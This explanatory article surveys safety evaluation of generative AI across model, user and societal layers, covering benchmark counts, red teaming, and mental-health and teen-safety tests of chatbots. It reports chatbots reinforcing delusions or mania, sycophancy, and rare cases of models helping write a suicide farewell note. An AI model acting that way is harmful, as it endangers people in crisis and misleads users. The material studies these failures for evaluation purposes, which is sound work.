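# Evaluating the safety of generative AI at three levels: the model, its users and society

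## Why safety testing was extended from the model to its users and society

Before a company releases a generative AI system, it normally runs safety tests. Most of these look at the model alone: evaluators send it prompts and grade the replies. Some researchers consider this too narrow, because a false answer does harm when somebody believes it, and a system with millions of users can change a labour market or the supply of news even if few single conversations look alarming. They propose evaluation at three levels: what the model can do, how it affects the people who use it, and how its widespread use affects society. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, sets out this proposal in detail. "Sociotechnical" means that the evaluation covers the people and institutions around a machine as well as the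 machine itself.

### What benchmarks and red teaming can tell

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. TruthfulQA, for example, consists of open-ended questions, and the score reflects how often a language model repeats falsehoods learned from human writing. Evaluators can run the same benchmark on two models, or on one model every week while it trains, and compare the scores. Benchmarks are cheap compared with studies with people, but not free. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that one run of HELM, a large suite of benchmarks from Stanford, on 30 models required $38,000 in access fees and 20,000 hours of processor time.

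A benchmark score describes how a model did on the items in the test set, but readers often take it to mean more. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of a test for harmful stereotypes that turned out to include harmless word pairs such as "Norwegian" and "salmon", which left it unclear what a bad score meant. A model can also do well on one benchmark and badly on another that supposedly measures the same thing, and its training data may have included the answers.

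Another problem is that developers start to train towards any test they run often. Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, summarise a formal argument by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Simon Zhuang. If someone cares about many things and an optimiser pursues a measure that covers only some of them, the optimiser eventually sacrifices the rest, and the outcome can become arbitrarily bad. The proof assumes that these things are independent of one another, which may not be true in real systems, but it is still a reason to worry about what the benchmark leaves out.

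In red teaming, also known as adversarial testing, people or programs deliberately try to get harmful output from the system. A successful attack proves that a failure is possible and, if the testers record their effort, gives some idea of how hard a malicious user would have to work. An unsuccessful attack proves much less, because testers are limited by their imagination, knowledge and skill, and new failures typically come to light after the system is released to the public. Red teaming also does not measure how often ordinary users will encounter the harmful output that a specialist was able to produce.

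Both methods end with the output. Neither involves watching what a reader does with it.

### The argument from safety engineering

The case for testing more than the model is older than generative AI. System safety, a branch of engineering, began in the 1950s with the American intercontinental missile programme, and its best-known theorist today is Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In MIT News' *Q&A with Nancy Leveson*, she says that engineers mistakenly learn as students to treat reliability and safety as the same thing. This mistake did little damage with older electromechanical machines, because engineers could test them exhaustively and remove the design errors before anyone used them. Only broken parts and operator errors could then cause accidents. Engineers cannot exhaustively test a system with a lot of software, and accidents now increasingly arise from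 unsafe interactions among components that all meet their requirements.

*System safety engineering* (2014) quotes Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World*: "Safety is a system property, not a component property". The system includes people and organisations. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Leveson argues that explanations of accidents should cover social and organisational structures as well as hardware.

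Several writers have applied this idea to AI. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, defines an AI system as technical artefacts, human agents and institutions, and argues that engineers can control safety only across all three. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) classes benchmark results for fairness, safety or alignment, however good, as properties of a component. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) criticises the International AI Safety Report for defining safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs, but acknowledges that the definition also mentions nefarious use and costly malfunctions, which already extend beyond the model.

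Weidinger and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that writes working code, which a competent programmer then misreads and applies in the wrong place. Testing whether the code works would not reveal the problem. Evaluators would need a record of what users did to learn that the code also needs to be legible.

The argument supports the conclusion that a model can pass every test of its parts and still be involved in an accident. How often this happens, and whether tests with users would catch the accident in time, are empirical questions it leaves open. The analogy is also imperfect. Engineers can say where a torpedo or missile system ends because it has a known purpose and a trained crew, whereas a chatbot may serve as tutor, search engine and confidant in the same afternoon.

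### Three layers of evaluation

Weidinger and colleagues divide evaluation according to what the evaluator examines. Each layer takes in more of the context in which harm could occur.

| Layer | Target | What evaluators measure | Groups of methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The AI system and its technical parts, in isolation | Errors, stereotypes or dangerous information in outputs; make-up of training data; side effects of filters; energy use | Human annotation; benchmarking; adversarial testing |
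| Human interaction | People who use the system or meet its output, and the person and system as a pair | Whether it works for different users; overreliance, misplaced trust, changed beliefs; quality of joint work | Behavioural experiments; user research; passive monitoring of use |
| Systemic | Society, the economy, the environment, or a single institution | Jobs, public trust, sameness of ideas, distribution of gains, local water and energy use | Staged release and pilot studies; impact assessments; forecasts and simulations |

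In human annotation at the capability layer, raters judge outputs against a set of criteria. Developers often calibrate automated tests against these labels, so the raters' backgrounds matter, and averaging the labels into one can hide a minority's disagreement. Safeguards also need testing at this layer. For example, a filter for toxic language may remove a disproportionate amount of text from or about certain groups.

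Evaluation at the human interaction layer always requires human participants. Some social scientists had proposed using language models as stand-ins for people, but in 2023 Weidinger and colleagues judged this too immature to support decisions about real systems. Behavioural experiments vary one factor under controlled conditions and are the best way to find a cause, but a small sample can miss a small effect, and a laboratory task may only loosely resemble real use. User research studies one application in one setting, such as a hospital, and its findings often do not transfer. Passive monitoring uses records of real use. It rarely isolates a cause, but it can run for months and detect effects that outlast the session, such as the changes researchers found in the skill and style of Go players who had practised with an AI teacher.

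Some harms appear only at the systemic layer. An effect may be too small to detect in one person but still matter across a population. Other effects may arise only when many people use the same system. For example, writers who all use one model may produce increasingly similar work. In a staged release or pilot study, a business or hospital adopts the system under close observation, but the results can mislead if mass adoption would cancel the effect. Impact assessments can take place before or after deployment. Those done afterward use real data, but they have trouble separating the effects of AI from those of other changes. Forecasts often compare what a model can do with the tasks in a job. This comparison shows that the job is exposed to AI, but not whether the worker will become more productive or lose the job.

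Weidinger and colleagues do not rank the three layers in the table or require evaluators to test them in order. Evaluators can work on all three at once, both before and after release. One group can inspect the training data while another studies the psychology of trust in machines and economists examine how comparable technologies affected employment. Society also shapes the model through the opinions of the people who label its data. However, Weidinger and Isaac (2023) report in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* that about 86 per cent of the evaluations they found concerned capability.

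### Misinformation at each layer

Evaluating a particular risk takes four steps. The evaluator chooses a target, usually a harm; operationalises it, turning a broad idea into something observable; takes the measurement; and judges the result against a standard. Most of the difficulty is in operationalisation, because nobody can observe a harm such as "misinformation" directly. Weidinger and colleagues therefore use a narrower concept to connect the harm to the metric, and choose different concepts at different layers.

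The obvious concept to test at the capability layer is factuality. Evaluators compare a model's statements with Wikipedia or a database of facts, or measure the share of statements they can trace to an identified source. These tests go out of date quickly on subjects where knowledge is changing, as it was with Covid-19, and counting traceable statements doesn't show whether the sources are reliable. A larger problem is that factuality doesn't measure how likely content is to mislead people. A generated video of a cat scuba diving is false but will fool hardly anyone, while a genuine photograph with a false caption may fool many. Evaluators therefore also measure credibility, for example by testing how closely generated images resemble real ones. Critics have found that automated scores of this kind agree poorly with what people see.

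At the human interaction layer, researchers evaluate deception and persuasion. They show participants a mixture of synthetic and human-made items and record which ones they take to be genuine, or they measure people's beliefs before and after exposure. These experiments can reveal effects that grading outputs would miss. Some evidence suggests that labelling one item "fake" makes people more likely to believe unlabelled items. If this holds for generative AI, a system could correctly label all its own images, pass a capability test for labelling, and still make unlabelled fakes from other sources more convincing. Weidinger and colleagues want researchers to test this again with generative systems.

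At the systemic layer, evaluators look at public trust in media and the amount of synthetic material in circulation. Population surveys can track trust. To study circulation, researchers have sampled what a whole country reads and watches, and one group compared activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, between places with different levels of access to a generative AI system. These effects appear only after many people have used a system for some time, so evaluators can forecast them before release but can measure them only afterwards.

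In May 2023, an AI-generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon spread on Twitter, several news outlets reported the explosion as real, and the American stock market dipped briefly. The incident involves all three layers. A capability test could have shown that an image generator could make a realistic picture of that kind. Finding out whether viewers would believe it requires an experiment with viewers. The newsrooms' failure to check it and the traders' reaction belong to the systemic layer.

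The remaining step, judging whether results are acceptable, is the least developed of the four. The same rate of factual error may be tolerable in a tool for novelists but unacceptable in an application that serves news. Weidinger and colleagues think that thresholds should come from expert groups, democratic institutions or deliberation that includes the people affected, but they set none at any layer in their misinformation example.

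### A framework with one dividing line

A few months before the DeepMind paper, *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) proposed a framework with two levels instead of DeepMind's three, built from workshops with experts in industry, academia, civil society and government. The first level is the base system, meaning a model and its components before they have been given an application. The current revision lists seven categories at this level: bias and stereotypes; cultural values and sensitive content; unequal performance across groups; privacy; financial costs; environmental costs; and the labour of people who label data and moderate content. The second level, people and society, has five: trustworthiness and autonomy; inequality, marginalisation and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity;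 and ecosystem and environment.

Both groups of researchers agree that tests without context give only a narrow view, but they classify different things. Solaiman and colleagues classify impacts, assigning each to either the base system or people and society, while noting links between the two. Weidinger and colleagues classify evaluations, so the same harm can come up at every layer. For example, Solaiman and colleagues place data labellers' working conditions under the base system, whereas Weidinger and colleagues place distress among labellers who read toxic output at the human interaction layer, because the evaluator has to survey or interview them. Weidinger and colleagues also measure energy use at the capability layer as an early indicator of harm, and look for the actual damage, such as a data centre's strain on local water, at the systemic layer.

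Solaiman and colleagues place overreliance, the habit of trusting a system more than it deserves, under people and society, with no separate layer for the individual user. Yet one of the tests they suggest for it is to ask a language model about things that do not exist and see whether it declines to answer. This may well be useful, since a model that invents fewer things gives people fewer errors to trust, but it tests the model's outputs and doesn't measure how much people rely on them. Under the DeepMind scheme it would count as a capability test, and overreliance itself would still need to be measured. However, that stricter classification makes it easier to overlook costs that arise before a system has any users, such as the expense of training, which Solaiman and colleagues list separately.

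### Objections to the three layers

One objection to the framework is that its layers overlap. Red teaming is a capability method when the evaluator scores the model's output, and a human interaction method when the evaluator records how hard it was for the tester to get that output. Weidinger and colleagues give this example and accept that the boundaries are gradual. Weidinger and Isaac call the layers a matter of degree, as is the division of work between developers, application builders and public bodies. Gradual boundaries do little to weaken the framework as a guide to what an evaluator might have forgotten. They matter more for anyone who counts evaluations by layer, since the totals then depend partly on how the coders classify mixed cases.

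The systemic layer raises a harder problem because it has no natural limit. Any widely used technology affects employment, politics, schooling and the climate, and each effect has further effects. Weidinger and colleagues do not answer this directly, but they observe that a systemic evaluation can be small, such as a study of care in one clinic, cheating in schools, or the water supply near one data centre. That makes a single study manageable, but it does not determine when enough studies have been done. They also concede that every evaluation is incomplete and that the choice of what to include rests on values. In the 2025 paper, Weidinger and colleagues advise starting with high-risk uses, such as medicine, law, education and finance, or with the most vulnerable groups. This helps evaluators set priorities, but it does not limit what the systemic layer covers.

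Unlike Leveson's torpedo, a general-purpose model has no fixed context, so if safety depends on context, it is unclear what an evaluator should test before release. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that the evaluator imagine a specific application, map the steps a user would take to reach a goal (software designers call this a critical user journey), and evaluate the system along that path, starting with the applications where failure would be worst. Behavioural experiments also help, because they often target general tendencies that operate in many applications, such as people's readiness to believe what they already think. Both suggestions are practical, but imagined journeys have the same weakness as red teaming, because they cover only the situations someone thinks of. Weidinger and colleagues say that such exercises cannot replace the study of actual use.

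The 2025 paper gives further reasons for this difficulty. Developers design these systems to be open-ended, and evaluators who cannot name a use fall back on vague targets such as "general intelligence". The same input can produce different outputs, so it is hard to trace a fault to a design choice. People also return to chatbots over weeks or months, and these relationships may develop in ways that a single test conversation cannot show.

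### Early evidence and late evidence

The timing of an evaluation is therefore as important as its subject. David Collingridge, who studied the social control of technology, described the problem in 1980. Early in a technology's life, society could control it but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, attributes the slowness to groups that have by then grown up around the technology and have an interest in keeping it going.

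The dilemma applies to all three layers. Inspecting training data can change what a model learns, but evaluators can only guess at the eventual harm. A survey of public trust after years of wide use can examine the harm itself, but by then people and firms have built their habits around the product. Leveson observes a similar problem in engineering companies, where designers often learn of hazards when the design is nearly complete and few cheap fixes remain.

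Weidinger and colleagues think the Collingridge dilemma is somewhat less severe for software, because developers can update a system after release, at a cost. They propose evaluating systems repeatedly, from planning through to monitoring after deployment. Collingridge himself favoured reversible decisions, keeping several technical options open at once, and technologies that still perform tolerably when people make mistakes. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more than they engage with the thinking behind it.

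Weidinger and colleagues (2025) cite medicine as an example of using early and late evidence together. Drugs pass through staged trials before approval, and doctors, patients and manufacturers report side effects afterwards. After Covid-19 vaccination began, reports to an American database helped reveal cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, among vaccinated people. Health authorities issued a warning and changed the dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17, the group most affected.

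## How many published evaluations go beyond the model

Several groups of researchers have collected published evaluations and counted how many test beyond the model. The best-known count comes from the DeepMind team that proposed the three layers. Weidinger and Isaac reported in October 2023 that 85.6 per cent of the evaluations the team had found concerned capability, 9.1 per cent human interaction and 5.3 per cent systemic effects. These figures are now three years old and date from when the field was studying GPT-4 and its contemporaries.

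### The DeepMind counts

The team included a paper or online report if it contained an evaluation and reported results from a generative AI system. An evaluation meant either a set of test inputs with a metric or the use of a method such as red teaming or a user study. The researchers then labelled each evaluation by risk area, by type of output (text, image, audio, video or a mixture) and by layer. The shares for the three layers add up to 100 per cent, so each evaluation, including mixed cases, apparently counted towards only one layer.

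Many capability tests involve people only as raters of the output. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) describes a Google test in which experts judged whether two versions of Gemini could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The test did not measure whether reading the answers would have made a person better able to build a weapon, so under the three-layer scheme it counts as human annotation and belongs to the capability layer. Counting every evaluation that involves people would give a higher figure than 9.1 per cent.

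For the 2023 count, the team pooled the evaluations that its co-authors and reviewers already knew. People at an AI company may well know more benchmarks than studies of classrooms or clinics, so the result could have reflected their reading. The peer-reviewed version, *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), partly addresses this concern. The team searched Google Scholar, Web of Science and the websites of AI policy organisations for English-language work published between January 2018 and mid-December 2023. They also checked the system cards of major models, followed citations and invited submissions through an online form. They found more than 200 evaluations, and again most looked at the model in isolation. Rauh and colleagues call this the "context gap" and describe it in words and in a chart by risk area, but they give no new overall percentages.

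Studies of users or society were more common for socioeconomic and environmental harms and for threats to human autonomy. Researchers had examined several other risks almost entirely at the capability layer. Rauh and colleagues attribute this focus on capability partly to release announcements, which supply many of the published evaluations and mostly report capability tests. They also point to habit, since AI developers know and like benchmarks. Within the capability layer, most evaluators tested outputs. Outsiders can send prompts to a commercial model but usually cannot inspect its training data or filters.

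The inclusion rule also affects the shares, because it counts a method only if somebody has applied it to a generative system. Decades of research on automation or trust in the media may help an evaluator anticipate systemic effects, but that research doesn't count by itself. Each evaluation counts once, so a benchmark that takes a month to assemble adds as much to the total as a year-long study of a hospital. Capability tests are cheaper and easier to repeat, so they would probably outnumber the others even in a well-run field, and nobody has proposed a correct ratio.

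Rauh and colleagues found four evaluations of audio output and none of video, so a developer who wanted to test a video generator for these harms had no ready-made method. Even the category with the most evaluations, representation and toxicity harms, had gaps. Of its 95 evaluations, 23 per cent measured bias through associations between occupations and two genders, and few covered religion, disability, age or social class.

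### Counts since 2023

Nobody appears to have repeated the count by layer since then, so the shares may have changed. Two later surveys cover related topics.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks. Because it includes only benchmarks, it covers little beyond the capability layer and cannot show how common user studies have become. In 143 of the benchmarks (68 per cent), the evaluator sends one prompt and grades one reply, so these tests cannot detect anything that develops over a conversation. About 89 per cent of the benchmarks use a fixed set of data, 79 per cent reduce safety mainly or entirely to a pass or fail rate, and 81 per cent look only for risks that researchers had already identified. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and describe the exact counts as indicative.

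They also work through an example of what a benchmark score lacks. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, refused 97.8 per cent of the self-harm prompts in one benchmark and 95.1 per cent of the prompts about hate or toxicity. These scores look much alike. Yu and colleagues then multiply each failure rate by the share of such requests in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations:

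estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

The calculation gives about 1 failure per 100,000 requests for self-harm and about 7 for hate or toxicity, because people make hateful or toxic requests more often and the model refuses them slightly less often. It assumes that benchmark prompts resemble what people really type, and the paper's printed results for violence and sexual content do not follow from its own formula. Even so, an estimate like this clearly requires a record of how people use the model, which more benchmarking cannot supply.

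In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) report a figure that looks more encouraging. They collected 791 measures from 257 computing papers that proposed ways to check whether an AI system follows ethical principles, and recorded which part of the system each measure assesses. About 57 per cent assess the model, 43 per cent the output, 25 per cent the interaction between user and output, and 16 per cent the data. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because a measure can belong to several categories.

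The large gap between 9.1 per cent and a quarter is not evidence of growth. Rismani and colleagues ended their main search at August 2023, despite the later publication date. Their survey also covered every kind of AI except robots, and included principles such as trust, which researchers can hardly study without asking or observing people. Of the 84 measures of trust, 81 concerned the user's interaction with the output, whereas 87.5 per cent of the fairness measures assessed the model or its output. The share of evaluations that involve users therefore depends heavily on which harms a survey includes. Rismani and colleagues have no category for society among their system components, so their survey has no figure to compare with the 5.3 per cent.

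### What developers publish when they release a model

A count of research papers does not show what companies test before release. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) examined what developers report. Between July and October 2025, they collected 186 sets of documents that developers had published when releasing a model, such as system cards, technical reports and blog posts. They added 248 sources published after a release. Of these, 211 came entirely from third parties (evaluators other than the model's developer), 17 came from developers, and 20 gave a developer's results for its own and competitors' models. They accepted peer-reviewed papers and public leaderboards as third-party studies.

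They scored the material on seven dimensions, all from the base-system level of the framework by Solaiman and colleagues. They deliberately left out the framework's other level, people and society, because those effects depend on how somebody deploys the model, and its developer may not know the setting. They therefore measured the easier part of the task. A developer could earn full marks on nearly every dimension without observing a single user, and the marks would not measure overreliance, inequality or lost jobs. The dimension that comes closest to an exception covers the labour of data workers and content moderators.

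Reuel and colleagues also excluded reports that developers produced with bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, because these covered subjects, such as biosecurity, that fall outside the seven dimensions. A low score therefore does not mean a company did little safety testing overall.

The scale runs from 0 to 3 and measures detail. A report gets 0 if it contains nothing on the dimension, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 if a reader could understand the evaluation properly or repeat it. For environmental and financial costs, a report also gets 1 if it gives technical details from which a reader could estimate the cost. Pairs of annotators scored 390 items independently and agreed exactly on 85 per cent of them.

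| Dimension | Release reports with nothing on it | Average score, second quarter of 2025 | Average score, third quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 0.32 | 1.09 |
| Sensitive content | 50% | 0.55 | 1.36 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Privacy | 83% | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 0.27 | 0.55 |
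| Data and moderation labour | 92% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| All seven | 67% | 0.28 | 0.66 |

The main comparison is between developers' own evaluations, which average 0.77, and third-party evaluations, which average 2.64. Reuel and colleagues do not define what the 0.77 covers. Weighting the paper's quarterly averages by the number of models gives only about 0.56 for the 186 release reports. Release reports from industry and non-profits also average 0.56, while those from universities average 0.77 and those from government bodies 0.36. The overall 0.77 probably also includes 191 scores for evaluations that developers published after release, which tended to be fuller. Those scores would have to average about 2.2 to make up the difference, which is plausible. It seems to be a coincidence that the universities' average is also 0.77.

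The average scores of 0.77 for release reports and 2.64 for third-party studies are not directly comparable. Every release report was scored on all seven dimensions and received a zero for any it didn't cover, while a third-party study was scored only on the subjects it addressed. A paper on bias, for example, lost no marks for leaving out electricity use. Without their zeros, the release reports would average about 1.7, going by the paper's totals. Developers do give less detail than outsiders when they report something, but much of the gap comes from the subjects they don't report on at all. Reuel and colleagues also found no third-party evaluations of data and moderation labour, a subject on which developers and their contractors hold most of the facts.

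The average for release reports has fallen unevenly over time. It was 1.25 in the third quarter of 2022, when the sample contains only four models, and 0.50 a year later. It rose to 0.69 in early 2024 and fell to 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025. In the next quarter it partly recovered to 0.66, mostly because of fuller reporting on bias, sensitive content and privacy. Environmental reporting continued to fall, and labour reporting stayed at zero.

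That recovery is based on only 11 models. Company averages range from 0 for xAI to 1.30 for Google, so a quarter's figure can jump depending on which companies released models. The long decline may also reflect which companies released models, so comparisons within one company are better evidence for it. Meta published detailed bias evaluations with its OPT model and the first two generations of Llama, but only vague mentions with its latest release in the sample. Reuel and colleagues saw similar declines at Google and Anthropic. Even Google's average, the highest of any developer, is closer to a vague mention than to a concrete result.

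### Weak tests and unpublished tests

These surveys count evaluations or grade how fully each one was reported. Rauh and colleagues did not check the quality of the evaluations they collected. Reuel and colleagues did not judge whether the methods were sound, so a bad test with excellent documentation would score 3.

Reviews of benchmark quality suggest that the large number of evaluations at the capability layer may overstate how well evaluators understand even the model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) summarises one such review, *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which began with 46,114 articles from leading machine-learning and language-processing venues and examined 445 papers on benchmarks. About 27 per cent of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means that their makers used material because it was easy to get, and many had unclear or contested definitions of what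 they measured. Only about a third of the entries in the review itself record a comparison with human performance. That review, which is unrelated to the paper by Rismani and colleagues despite its title, covers benchmarks for language models in general. Among the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues examined, just 36 distinguished more serious harms from less serious ones, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. These reviews do not show whether the much smaller group of studies on users and society is any better.

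Counting publications also misses evaluations that companies run but don't publish. Rauh and colleagues acknowledge that an apparent gap may mean that nobody assessed a harm or that somebody did but never reported it. Reuel and colleagues found that OpenAI's fairness results for GPT-3.5 became public a year and a half after the model did, and one company employee told them that firms omit environmental figures to avoid looking bad. The undercount could be largest at the human interaction layer, because chatbot companies hold the records of how people use their products and decide which findings to release.

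## Release tests that grade what the model says

The survey of release reports by Reuel and colleagues left out harms to users, because a developer may not know how others will deploy its model. That reason does not apply to ChatGPT, which OpenAI runs itself. OpenAI's 2025 statement *Helping people when they need it most* listed emotional reliance, mental health emergencies and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) among the problems the company was working on. The company also said that GPT-5, then its new default model, gave over 25 per cent fewer poor replies in mental health emergencies than the older GPT-4o. In October 2025 it published results from a new and much harder test, in which the August version of GPT-5 passed only about a quarter of the mental health cases.

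### The October 2025 test of GPT-5

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the 15 August version of GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, with an update from 3 October. More than 170 mental health experts had worked with the company on the update, which was meant to help ChatGPT recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support. OpenAI published the addendum on 27 October, after the update had been in use for three weeks.

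The test starts from OpenAI's policies on what its models may not produce. For emotional reliance, these cover output related to unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it. For mental health, they cover replies to a user who shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. The company then assembled difficult conversations, built around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal replies. The model under test answers, and a second language model, the grader, checks the answer against the policy. The score, called "not_unsafe", is a simple proportion:

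not_unsafe = replies the grader did not judge disallowed ÷ all replies graded

A score of 1 means the grader found no violations. A dull or useless reply passes as long as it breaks no rule.

| Test set | August version | October version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health (new) | 0.273 | 0.926 | +0.653 |
| Emotional reliance (new) | 0.507 | 0.976 | +0.469 |
| Instructions for self-harm | 0.805 | 0.890 | +0.085 |
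| Intent to self-harm | 0.874 | 0.933 | +0.059 |
| Extremism | 0.933 | 0.925 | −0.008 |

On the two new sets, failures fell from about 49 to 2 in every 100 replies for emotional reliance, and from about 73 to 7 for mental health. No other category in the addendum improved by more than 12.5 replies in every 100. OpenAI had focused this update on distress, so one would expect a larger gain there.

But some of the gain probably comes from how OpenAI chose the conversations. If a tester collects cases that a model handled badly, that model will almost inevitably score badly on them. Another model will tend to do better even if it is no safer overall, because it will fail on different cases. Even the same model might improve a little on a second run, since its replies vary. OpenAI warns that error rates on these sets do not represent average traffic, so the 0.273 does not mean that ChatGPT mishandled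 three quarters of its conversations with people in psychosis or mania. OpenAI puts the overall reduction in undesired replies at 65 to 80 per cent, which is a big improvement but smaller than the drop of 90 per cent or more in failures on the two new tests.

The addendum does not give the number of conversations in each set, a margin of error, or how often the grader agrees with a clinician, all of which a reader would need to judge the scores. Without the number of conversations and the margin of error, nobody outside the company can tell whether the small drop in the extremism score is a real decline or due to chance.

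OpenAI also ran the new tests on the August model only after its launch, because the tests did not exist before then. The company added them to its pre-release review with the next model, GPT-5.1, in November 2025.

### Long conversations with a fixed script

According to the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), the hard conversations are typically very long, and OpenAI seeds the earlier turns with undesired replies from past models. Suppose an older model has spent twenty turns agreeing that a user's neighbours are sending coded messages. The model under test receives this transcript as if it were its own conversation and has to write the next reply. It can keep agreeing or begin to correct the earlier replies. A test with a single prompt would miss failures that depend on earlier turns.

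GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October version of GPT-5 on both mental health and emotional reliance, but better than the August version. Much of the October gain evidently carried over to a different model, which is some reassurance about the October result. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 despite the slight declines and said it would keep investigating. For the companion model, GPT-5.1 Thinking, the offline test showed a slight decline on emotional reliance, while early measurements on live traffic showed an improvement. This is one reason to be careful about using the test to predict how a model will behave after release.

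However many fixed scripts a test uses, the model under test did not write the earlier turns, and its own replies might have kept the conversation from reaching that point. The test also ends with the model's reply, so it can't detect harm the model might cause later in the conversation.

### Simulated users

Evaluators can also test a model in a conversation that develops turn by turn. They write a description of a person, including their situation, mood and way of talking, and instruct a language model to play that person. The simulated user sends a message, the model under test answers, and the simulated user replies to that answer. After a set number of turns, or when the conversation reaches some other stopping point, a third model grades the transcript. Evaluators can use the same character and crisis to test every model on the market, and the conversations will differ because the models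 respond differently.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes tests of this kind for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, in which adversarial simulated users try to draw out bad replies. The tests check every reply the model gives, rather than just the final one as in OpenAI's standard tests, and report the share that complies with policy. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all three areas.

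That share is measured per message, but a user experiences a whole conversation. If each reply had an independent 98 per cent chance of complying, a conversation with 30 replies would have a 0.98³⁰, or about 55 per cent, chance of containing no violation. Real failures probably cluster, since a model that has accepted a delusion once is likely to accept it again, so fewer conversations would contain violations, but those that did would contain more of them. A score per message cannot distinguish these two patterns.

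Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, ran the largest independent test with simulated users. In August 2026 it published results from more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 variants of models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The simulated users had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and many were deliberately difficult cases. Automated judges looked for 14 behaviours that more than 30 clinical experts had helped to define and validate. Half of these behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, while the rest are more exploratory.

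Because Transluce used the same characters in every test, it could compare models across developers and over time. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69 to 82 per cent of the simulated conversations. The newest models did so in roughly 2 to 36 per cent, depending on the model, and they almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. In the few exceptions, the model mostly treated the user's situation as a practical task. It helped write a farewell note, or a piece of creative writing whose details suggested that the story was about the user's own suicide.

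Transluce tested the older models through the interface for software developers because the companies no longer offered them in their chatbot apps. Those apps may have had additional safeguards, so the comparison shows how the generations of models differ, but not necessarily how the products people used differed. The range for products, 2 to 36 per cent, is also so wide that "newer models are safer" would be poor advice to somebody choosing between two of them.

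The method's weak point is the simulated user. Language models have improved a lot since Weidinger and colleagues judged them too immature for this role in 2023, but they still simulate only what a user writes. A model can write like somebody in a manic episode without sleeping less, spending money or coming back the next night. The conversations in the Transluce study were also short, averaging around 20 messages counting both sides, while a person's attachment to a chatbot may take weeks to form.

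Transluce tried to make its characters more realistic by using anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude on these subjects. It also checked both the simulators and the judges with human labels and automated diagnostics. Another project, SIM-VAIL, had clinicians annotate simulated conversations in a validation study (supplement to *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, 2026). Checks like these can show that a transcript looks plausible and that the judge marks it as a clinician would, but not how the same replies would have affected a real person.

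### Tests that take account of who the user is

Advice on cutting calories is harmless for many adults but can be dangerous for a teenager with an eating disorder, and a grader who sees only the text can't tell which it is. Some tests therefore grade replies against a standard that depends on a fact about the user.

For the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI tested the model on difficult examples drawn from real use and graded its replies against stricter, teen-specific rules in six categories: sexual content, emotional reliance, eating disorders, self-harm, gore, and age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. For example, the rules forbid the model from engaging in romantic roleplay or presenting itself as a substitute for real-world relationships. OpenAI reports gains over GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, with the largest in eating disorders and in age-restricted goods and dangerous activities.

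A month later, the same test produced a worse result for a smaller model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is the card for the models that replaced GPT-5.6 in ordinary ChatGPT conversations from 7 October. Luna went to people who use ChatGPT free or on the cheapest paid plan. According to 华尔街见闻's *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, Luna scored 0.734 for emotional reliance among under-18s, compared with 0.927 for the model it replaced. This means failures on these hard cases rose from about 7 to 27 in every 100. The article also reports lower scores on self-harm, gore and sexual content. The flagship model's good results were therefore a poor guide to the safety of Luna, the model most teenagers without a subscription would be using.

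The Astra tests for under-18s assume that the teen protections are switched on. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, outside testers examined the product itself. They ran a set of prompts on teen accounts in July and early August, and again after OpenAI launched a teen mode on 18 August, sending more than 4,000 prompts in all. With teen mode on, ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, but it failed to refer users to crisis support in more than one in four of the cases where the testers thought it should have.

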